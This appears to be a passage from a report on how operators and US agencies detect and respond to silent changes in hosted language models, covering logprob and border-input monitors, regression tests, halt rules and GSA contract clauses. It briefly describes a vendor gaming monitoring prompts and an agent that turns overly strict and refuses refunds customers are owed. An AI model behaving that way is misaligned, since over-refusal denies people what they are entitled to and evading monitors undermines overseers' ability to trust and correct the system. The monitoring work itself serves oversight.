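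A bank can make good use of notice only if it can finish its tests before the change takes effect. If its staff need five working days to check 500 old complaints, three days' notice of a redirect is too short, and the bank should pin a version elsewhere or automate the checks. For an urgent change, it needs a smaller test that it can finish within an hour, perhaps on the 50 complaints where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

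The earliest warning a vendor can give of an unknown fault is that it is investigating. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August 2025, about two weeks before it reported the causes. A bank that heard about the investigation on the first day could have sent every refund above $100 to a clerk until Anthropic finished. Vendors may be reluctant to publish suspicions that could prove wrong, but an unnecessary precaution of this kind would take up only some clerks' time.

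A vendor's repair is also a change that can disrupt operators. OpenAI was right to restore the old GPT-4o urgently, but an operator that had spent the weekend rewriting its instructions to make the new version less agreeable could have found on Tuesday that its agent had become too strict and was refusing refunds that customers were owed.

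## Detecting changes from outside: two monitoring experiments

An operator can check for unannounced changes by regularly sending the model the same prompts and comparing the replies. The hypothetical bank with the refund agent would depend less on its vendor for notice, and might catch faults that the vendor had not yet found. But an unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt, so the bank has to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. Timothée Chauvin, a computer scientist at the University of Rennes, and colleagues have tested two ways of doing this that are cheap enough to run every hour.

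### Logprob Tracking

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the reply. A token with a 50% chance has a log probability, or logprob, of −0.69, and one with a 25% chance has −1.39.

If an update lowered the chance of a particular first token from 70% to 65%, the bank would have to count several hundred replies to notice, but a handful of logprobs would show the change.

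Logprobs also vary a little when nothing has changed. A vendor's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number grouped together can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers. The chip rounds as it adds, so a different order gives a slightly different total. Consecutive requests may also go to different chips. In August 2025 Chauvin's team repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, and the logprobs fluctuated around a steady average.

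The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* therefore compares averages. The monitor sends "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs. It repeats this several times in an earlier period and several times in a later one. If *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the average logprobs of *k* tokens in the earlier period, and *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are their averages in the later one, the test statistic is

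*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ|) / *k*

If three tokens averaged −0.7, −1.4 and −2.3 before and −0.9, −1.2 and −2.3 after, *S* would be 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. To judge whether a difference this large is unusual, the researchers pool all the samples, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much. If they do in fewer than 5% of the splits, chance is a poor explanation.

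The team tested the method on five small open-weight models and 290 altered copies of them. Its ROC AUC, the probability that it gives a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one, was 0.915. Guessing would score 0.5. The method could detect a single step of further training on one conversation and the deletion of about one weight in 1,000. Using a quiz of 100 algebra questions instead scored 0.878 overall, but detected deletions reliably only when at least one weight in 16 was missing.

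Checking GPT-4.1 every hour costs about $0.14 a year with Logprob Tracking and would cost $332 with the algebra quiz. Logprob Tracking costs so little because a year of checks is only 8,760 requests of two or three tokens each.

The team monitored 189 endpoints (each one model at one vendor) on live APIs and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The team observed those endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, and seeing no changes in that time is statistically compatible with up to one change per endpoint every 2.3 years.

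The true number of changes was probably higher, because the team used a much stricter rule on live APIs than in the laboratory. It flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The strict rule is sensible for researchers making public accusations against a vendor, but a bank would want to know about smaller shifts.

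### Border inputs

Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin's team tested on the marketplace OpenRouter returned logprobs. For APIs that don't, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking, which needs only the first token of each reply.

The method relies on temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If two tokens are far ahead of all the others and their scores differ by a gap *g*, the model picks the leading one with probability

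*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the gap. If the two scores are exactly tied, the model picks each token half the time at any temperature above zero, but at a low temperature even a tiny change in the scores upsets the balance. The table shows what happens when an update widens the gap by 0.02.

| Gap before the update | Temperature | Leading token before | Leading token after | Typical split of 20 replies, before and after |
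| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 10 and 10; 10 and 10 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 88% | 10 and 10; 18 and 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 20 and 0; 20 and 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the bank would need about 60,000 replies to detect the same shift reliably. Twenty replies are usually enough at 0.01, but only if the prompt initially leaves two tokens tied as the most likely. Chauvin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the model becomes easy to detect on a prompt with such a tie and nearly impossible to detect on one without it.

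Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. This is probably because computers round the scores and servers vary slightly. To find ties, the monitor sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The team searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 vendors, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints.

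Chauvin also reports that many APIs behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, and the team is not sure why. A bank should therefore search and monitor at the same temperature.

In laboratory tests on nine small models, five border inputs with three samples each gave an ROC AUC of 0.9. Running these checks hourly would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that used only replies reached 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

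For the live test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's redirect of a Mistral model, which the company had announced, so the method detected at least one known change. The researchers suspect that similar redirects explain two others, at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

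### Model equality testing and its successors

Earlier methods of detecting changed models cost more. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole passages of text. The test collects about 250 replies of up to 50 tokens from an API, and the same number from a trusted reference, such as the developer's published weights. It then counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies match less often between the two collections than within each one, the API is probably running something different.

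The test detected a typical alteration, such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some were further from those weights than an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1, which is cheap for a single purchase decision, but a bank that repeated it every hour would spend thousands of dollars a year.

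*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that one service's "GPT-5" differed from the real one on two benchmarks. It warns that passing the test does not guarantee that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that may suit more operators. It sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all, and compares the replies with an earlier set. The prompts are the same for every model, so nobody has to search for border inputs again after a change. The monitor also adds up evidence from successive checks, which lets it detect changes too small to show in one. It detected a switch to another model version, or to lower precision, at the next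 check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In December 2025 this monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Vendors have explained few alarms in this field so clearly. A month earlier, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at another host, DeepInfra, had raised an alarm, while checks of the developer's own API raised none. Alarms every few hours are useless for detecting the next change, but they are a good reason to choose another host.

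### What an outside monitor misses

Both of Chauvin's methods need log probabilities or custom temperatures, which several of the strongest models of 2026 no longer offer. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra supports neither. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though one customer in the thread was still getting log probabilities from GPT-5.1. LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many vendors' models, warns that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets a custom temperature.

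Claude 5 Sonnet is harder to monitor this way, because OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the temperature setting "will be ignored". A monitor that set the temperature to zero would get ordinary random replies and no error. Nearly every prompt with several plausible answers would look like a border input, but none would be sensitive to a small change.

Reasoning models cause another problem because they generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Chauvin's team could not monitor two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock because Amazon's API did not show where the reasoning began. Results for the same model can also depend on whether it is accessed through a host. In an earlier search, the team found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none on Bedrock after almost 15,000 requests.

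The 78% figure provides little evidence about expensive models, because the team excluded any endpoint that cost more than an average of $0.50 per million tokens. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, far above that limit.

Vendors have a fair reason to withhold logprobs, since researchers have used them to recover secret details of a model's design. Chauvin accepts this for the most advanced models and asks for logprobs mainly from open-weight and older ones. When a vendor withholds logprobs, the bank could use a method that works on ordinary replies, like the one Leshin and colleagues built. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes a simpler test, based on one-token answers and the patterns in a model's supposedly random choices, such as which numbers it picks most often. The test is mainly meant to identify which model is answering, so it may be less sensitive to small updates.

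Several systems may also serve requests under one model name. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` values are supposed to distinguish them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values for six model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and account. They found between 37 and 223 distinct values for each name, even for dated snapshots, and no single value accounted for more than 19% of a model's responses. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

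A bank that reran its tests whenever the value changed would be testing constantly. But many of these differences may be harmless. Ristea and Mavroudis saw 129 values for `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, one of the six names. Logprob Tracking had found no change in that snapshot between June and December 2025. The periods do not overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive, but OpenAI's configurations probably differ far more often than the model's behaviour does.

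A monitor that sends few requests can easily miss a fault that affects only some servers. When Anthropic began misrouting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, a check with 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server. A vendor that deliberately sends a few requests to a cheaper model is just as hard to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case, but the auditor needs a copy of the real model's weights, which rules out Claude and GPT-6.

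A dishonest vendor could also recognise the monitoring prompts and handle them differently. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no prompt-based test can catch a vendor that has prepared for the prompts. Chauvin's team points out that getting caught doing this would damage a vendor's reputation more than undisclosed updates would. For a bank buying directly from a large developer, honest mistakes are a more likely danger than deception.

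The most important limit of these methods is that they can show that something changed, but not whether it matters. A new chip could trigger the same alarm as a model that has started paying everybody. One suspected change at the host Chutes affected only how the software spelled out the tokens, not their probabilities. The methods may also miss a change that matters. A monitor that sends the letter "x" would probably have missed both the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and its repair.

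### A regression test on the bank's own complaints

To find out whether a change matters, the bank has to test the model on the bank's own work. A regression test runs a fixed set of cases with known answers and checks whether the results have become worse. For the refund agent, the cases could be old complaints where experienced clerks have agreed on the right answer. The test would use the agent's real instructions and tools, but with a dummy payments system so that no money moves.

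Such a test needs many more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose the agent normally decides 94% of complaints correctly and a change reduces this to 90%. In a set of 50 complaints, that is a drop from 47 correct answers to 45, which could easily be luck. The standard formula for comparing two separate samples is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10] / 0.04²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is about 720 cases per run.

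The bank can test with fewer complaints if it runs the same ones each time and compares the answers one by one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, shows why this works. It examines how to tell whether making a model faster has also made it less accurate. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, provide no evidence of a difference, so the comparison counts only flips, the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the model has not become worse, a flip is as likely to be an improvement as a mistake.

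Suppose the bank runs 720 complaints and 57 answers flip, 43 for the worse and 14 for the better. If the model were no worse, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 10,000 runs. With a large enough set of cases, Kübler and colleagues could confidently detect an accuracy drop of only 0.3 percentage points.

The next table gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detection at 5% significance. The last column assumes that the bank looks only for falls and that 2% of answers improve by chance.

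| Fall from 94% | Extra wrong decisions an hour, at 40 decisions a minute | Cases per run, separate samples | Cases per run, same complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 240 | 150 | 90 |
| 4 points | 96 | 720 | 310 |
| 2 points | 48 | 2,550 | 930 |
| 1 point | 24 | 9,540 | 3,100 |

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, and cut one large benchmark by almost half this way. The bank could drop many complaints that every model handles correctly, but it should keep some because a fault in the serving software can also spoil easy answers.

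A run of 720 complaints costs about $8 at GPT-6 Sol's prices if each complaint uses 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Daily runs would cost about $2,900 a year, and hourly runs about $69,000. Preparing 720 reliable answers would probably cost more than either the daily runs or the monitoring software, and the bank has to revise the answers whenever its refund policy changes.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators test a model update before adopting it, as they would any other change to a software component. That is good advice for a new snapshot, which the bank can decline, but it doesn't help with a change made under the same model name, because the new version is already serving customers when the test begins.

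### When an alarm should reach the halt authority

A monitor based on border inputs or logprobs can run every hour for a few dollars a year, but it does not show whether a change is good or bad. The regression test does, but it is too expensive to run every hour. The bank could therefore run the monitor hourly and the regression test daily, with an extra regression test whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

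If accuracy fell by four points just after the daily test, the agent would make about 2,300 extra wrong decisions before the next test without the monitor. If the monitor raised an alarm within two hours and the regression test took 15 minutes, the agent would make about 216 extra wrong decisions.

The bank has to choose when the monitor raises an alarm. With one border input and 20 replies an hour, it could set the alarm at 16 or more identical replies. This would catch the shift from 50% to 88% in 92% of checks, but an unchanged model would also set off the alarm in 1.2% of checks, or 103 times a year. If the bank waits for two such results in a row, false alarms fall to about one a year, and the monitor still catches the shift within two hours 84% of the time.

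In their live test, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days. A bank that waited that long would make more than 9,000 extra wrong decisions in the meantime.

An alarm from the monitor should automatically start the regression test and send large refunds to a clerk until the result arrives. It should not normally wake the person with halt authority. The regression test needs its own threshold, and the cost of a mistaken stop matters in setting it. The table assumes daily runs of the same 720 complaints, with 8% of the answers flipping after a change.

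| False-alarm rate per run | False alarms a year | Chance that one run catches a four-point fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18 | 98% |
| 1% | About 4 | 93% |
| 0.1% | About one every three years | 76% |

For the refund agent, 1% is reasonable because four unnecessary pauses a year would do little harm. A bank using a model to detect fraud might prefer 0.1% and run a larger test after a suspicious result before switching anything off.

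The bank could give its staff the following rules:

| Result | Who acts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor raises an alarm | Software | Start the regression test; send refunds above $100 to a clerk |
| The regression test passes | An engineer, the next working day | Ask the vendor what changed; set a new baseline for the monitor |
| The regression test fails at the 1% level | The clerk with halt authority, at any hour | Stop refunds and start the fallback |
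| The regression test has not finished after 30 minutes | The clerk with halt authority | Stop refunds until it has |
| The agent tries to pay the wrong customer in any test case | The clerk with halt authority | Stop refunds immediately |

The last rule needs no statistics because a single attempt to send a customer's refund to somebody else is serious enough to justify a pause. A four-point fall in accuracy, by contrast, is an average over hundreds of decisions.

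If staff repeat a failed test, they should count both runs together rather than accept only a better second result. An intermittent fault like Anthropic's in August 2025 can easily fail to appear in the second run.

The bank should also keep the regression results from the agent's launch and compare every later run with them. A run of 720 complaints will usually miss a one-point fall in accuracy, so if the bank compared each run only with the previous month's, the model could lose a point a month for four months without failing a test. By then the agent would be making 96 extra wrong decisions an hour.

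## US federal agencies: officials who can suspend AI and a contract clause on notice

A bank that monitors its vendor's model usually learns of a change after it has taken effect. The US government, a far larger customer, has tried to get earlier warning by writing notice requirements into its contracts. It also expects its agencies to be ready to stop AI systems themselves.

### The duty to discontinue

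The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a hosted model to sort 3,000 disability claims each working day into approvals, refusals and claims that need more evidence. If caseworkers mostly follow the model's recommendation, the system is high-impact. M-25-21 then requires the agency to provide human oversight and intervention, and have a plan to discontinue the system if it performs badly.

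Agencies explain in compliance plans how they will follow the memorandum. The plans of the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau give a named role the power to suspend or terminate an AI use. If the person in that role can act without asking anyone, this is full halt authority, which the EU AI Act does not require. But a senior official in a large department may be slow to hear that the model has started refusing every claim with a missing page. The agency would do well to let a caseworkers' supervisor suspend the system for a day while staff report the problem to that official.

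M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it and to monitor it afterwards. It does not require them to rehearse discontinuing it, although a rehearsal would expose the weakest part of many plans, which is the staff's capacity to do the work without the model. If an agency receives 3,000 disability claims a day and has 60 caseworkers who can each decide 20 without the model, 1,800 claims will be left undecided each day. A two-week suspension would leave 18,000 disabled people waiting for money, and an official who expects that will hesitate to order it.

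An agency can stop a model much more easily if little depends on it, which may be why the Office of Personnel Management could block Claude within a day in February 2026.

### A contract clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, so its terms reach much of the federal government. In March 2026 it published draft clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). On 17 June it issued a narrower draft about government data in large language models. The accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August.

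GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which its contracting staff follow in place of the published regulation. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use it immediately in new contracts and may add it to existing ones. It became mandatory on 19 October. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. As of October, GSA had not said when it would start the formal rulemaking.

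The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and processes government data. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. The contractor, meaning the company that signs the contract with the government, may be the model's vendor or a firm that built software on another company's model.

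| Point | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the AI systems disclosed to the agency, or to their providers | 30 days' notice of material changes; immediate notice of emergency changes | Apparently no advance notice |
| Changes that weaken safeguards or performance | Notice within 7 days of identifying them | The same | The same |
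| Access to a successor model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones | The same periods | The same, with an exception if a third party retires the model |
| Government's own tests | Contractor must provide the tools | Allowed | Contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
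| Suppliers further down the chain | Contractor answers for them | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms for subcontractors that handle government data |

The successor terms changed little between the drafts. The March draft already had the same periods for successor access as the June draft and asked only for "reasonable effort". PilieroMazza, a law firm, nonetheless described the June draft's obligations as "far more detailed and enforceable" for the contractors it covered.

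### What counts as a material change

GSA used the phrase "material change" in March without defining it. It added a definition in June, as Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The draft required 30 days' notice of planned changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Companies that commented on the definition read it as covering almost anything that could affect the system.

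Under the final clause, a change's results determine whether the contractor must give notice. Will reports that the duty covers a "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model's answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm the contractor found.

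Suppose the benefits agency's vendor plans to replace its sampling code on 1 June. Under the June draft, if the change counted as material, the agency would have been notified by 2 May and could have prepared its tests. Under the final clause, it would be notified only if the contractor found that the system had become materially worse. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven-day notice period starts at that discovery, so the notice does not warn the agency in advance.

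If the contractor needed two weeks to find the problem and took the full seven days to report it, the agency would process 45,000 claims in the meantime. A change that made 2% more of the decisions wrong would affect 900 people. The rule also gives contractors a reason not to test their updates, since a company that never tests will never identify a harmful one. A better rule would start the reporting period on the day of the change and require the contractor to test within a week.

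According to Zava, another term requires the contractor to supply a summary of the system's recorded steps, including which model each request went to, through a documented interface. The agency could use these records to find out afterwards whether a vendor had redirected an old model name to a new model, but only to the extent that the system keeps them.

### Reaching the developer

The contractor can pass on only what it knows, and the developer usually knows more. In March, GSA made the contractor responsible for its service providers' compliance. In June, it divided those providers into four roles, including model developers, and wrote terms for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms would apply to companies with no government contract.

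They would do so by flowdown, in which the contractor copies the government's terms into its contracts with suppliers. Venable describes a second route in the June draft, a written statement from the supplier that it complies (an attestation). A large developer is more likely to sign a statement than to renegotiate its standard contract for one reseller. But a statement protects the agency less, because the agency may have no contract with the developer to enforce if, for example, the developer attests in January that it reports harmful changes and then doesn't report one in May.

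GSA kept both routes in the final clause and also accepts records of the contractor's own checks on its suppliers. However, it defined a subcontractor as a company that handles government data. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had objected that flowdown was unworkable for developers of open-weight models. This objection was reasonable, because a developer that publishes its weights may not know that a contractor is using them. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

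That principle makes sense for protecting data but works badly for notice of changes. Anthropic cannot see the prompts when it supplies Claude to the Pentagon's hosts. A developer with the same arrangement at a civilian agency might fall outside the definition of a subcontractor, even though it would know the most about how the next version differs.

The exception for retirements has the same weakness. If a third party controls a model's retirement, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of receiving that party's notice, and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Anthropic announced on 30 September that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, so a contractor that waited until the fifth business day would still have given the agency 54 days' notice. But xAI gave its customers less than ten days' notice in May, so the same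 delay would have left an agency three days to test a replacement.

### The government's tests and its right to suspend

The government can run its own automated tests on the model. This partly makes up for the weak notice terms, because an agency that tests every night doesn't have to wait for the contractor to identify a problem. The March draft did not require the government to show the contractor its test questions. Agencies have good reason to keep them private, because a contractor that knew the 720 claims in a test could tune the system to pass it.

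The tests cover the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. Zava would try this during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model shows little about the service staff will use. The benefits agency's version might have a different safety filter, older instructions or a connection to the wrong database.

GSA strengthened the government's right to suspend a model in the final clause, which allows suspension "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", so a contractor could have disputed whether there was a performance issue. An agency that reaches a model through its own software can stop sending requests, but the right is useful if the contractor's software sends out the refusal letters. A bank whose debt collector uses its own AI agent is in a similar position but lacks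 this contractual right.

Officials who can suspend a model without giving a reason could suspend it for a bad reason. The government's tests may cover "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what this phrase meant and that officials could use it to refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less opportunity for political use than the earlier drafts, but still some. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives vendors reason to take this risk seriously. Requiring officials to record the reason for each suspension within, say, two days would discourage abuse without delaying an urgent stop.

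If the government terminates the contract for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the agency would bear any decommissioning costs above $1 million.

### Industry's objections and three changes

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Commenters objected that almost any software change "could" affect an AI system, and that nobody could report them all. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the clause departed from commercial practice. GovWin IQ had already warned in *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* that small businesses on platforms with frequent vendor updates might struggle to keep up with the notices required by the March draft.

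These objections come mostly from companies that sell to the government, but the first has independent support. Researchers found 223 configuration values behind a single OpenAI model name.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to replace the absolute wording with a risk-based standard modelled on NIST's framework. The contractor would report a change according to the risk it posed. But that risk depends on how the model is used, which the vendor may know little about. An update that shortens answers would be harmless in a chatbot that gives opening hours, but in the benefits agency's refusal letters it could remove the reasons a claimant needs to appeal.

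The objection is weakest for a new snapshot. The vendor has already trained and named the model and chosen a release date, so giving 30 days' notice adds almost no burden. The final clause still gives the agency time to test the successor, but GSA's March draft did not define major and minor versions, and developers number their models as they like. A contractor could halve the agency's testing time by calling a substantially retrained model a minor version.

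Changes to a safety filter are a harder case. Disability claims often describe violence, abuse or self-harm, and a stricter filter might block some of them, so the agency would want to know beforehand. But a vendor should not wait 30 days to make an urgent fix, and most filter changes will not affect any claims. The June draft sensibly allowed emergency changes with immediate notice.

The final clause deals with filters less well. The contractor must report a looser filter if it materially weakens the guardrails, but a stricter one only if the contractor notices that it has made the system perform worse. The agency might therefore never hear about a filter that blocks claimants.

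The objection to advance notice is plainly right for a serving bug, but the seven-day rule is slow. Anthropic took 38 days to report the causes of the faults that damaged Claude's answers in August 2025. A contractor that identified the change only then could have taken another week to tell the agency. An agency could argue that Anthropic identified the change earlier, when it opened its investigation in late August. GSA could settle the point in the formal regulation by requiring notice when an investigation opens.

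The formal regulation could also have vendors record every change in a machine-readable log. They would notify a person only of a new model, a changed safety filter or a failure on tests that the agency and the contractor had agreed in advance. This would meet most of the industry's objection about volume, although vendors would still have to disclose more about their infrastructure than they do now.

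### What a private operator could ask for

Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause when they renew a contract, "without assuming GSA's bargaining power". The hypothetical bank has very little bargaining power because it would spend so little. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, an agent that handles 40 refunds a minute would cost about $230,000 a year, assuming 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per refund. By comparison, the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million.

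Some of the terms are still easy to get. A reseller can promise to forward the developer's retirement notices, which takes only an email, and the bank should ask for them within one business day instead of GSA's five. The bank often won't have to negotiate for time to evaluate a successor, because the larger developers' standard policies already give at least 60 days' notice before a generally available model retires. The successor has to be available during that period, and Zava suggests asking when the evaluation period starts and which endpoint the bank can test.

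The bank would then run both models on the same complaints and compare the share of acceptable answers, the failed tasks, the speed and the cost of each completed task. Vendors can also withdraw the tools used to run these tests. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the day that version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire. A bank that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests when it needed them to compare the models.

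Customers will find it harder to get notice that a model has become worse. A vendor may fear that each notice will be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit, and it has little reason to accept that risk for $230,000 a year. The bank's best argument is that the vendor may already have to write such notices for federal customers. The bank could ask for a copy of any notice about a model it also uses, which would cost the vendor almost nothing extra. The copies would not help if the government's version ran on separate servers with its own filters. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must have a written agreement with their model vendor from December 2027, and they will be able to raise the subject of these notices then.

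GSA's final clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking. This greatly strengthens the government's other rights, but the bank is very unlikely to get the same term. A bank normally accepts the vendor's terms, so a salesperson's promise of notice may be worthless if the standard contract lets the vendor change the service at any time. The bank's lawyers should make sure that the negotiated promise takes priority over the standard contract.

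If the vendor refuses all of this, the bank can rely less on the contract by buying from a host whose published policy suits it, avoiding aliases and keeping a second vendor's model tested. It can also negotiate a right to leave without penalty if the model fails an agreed test. A reseller may accept this more readily than a duty to report changes it cannot see.

The notice arrangement should be tested with a drill, just as a stop function should. The vendor could send a dummy notice to the agreed address on a Friday evening, and the bank could measure how long it takes someone to start the regression test. The drill could also reveal that the address belongs to a procurement manager who has left, before a real notice is missed.
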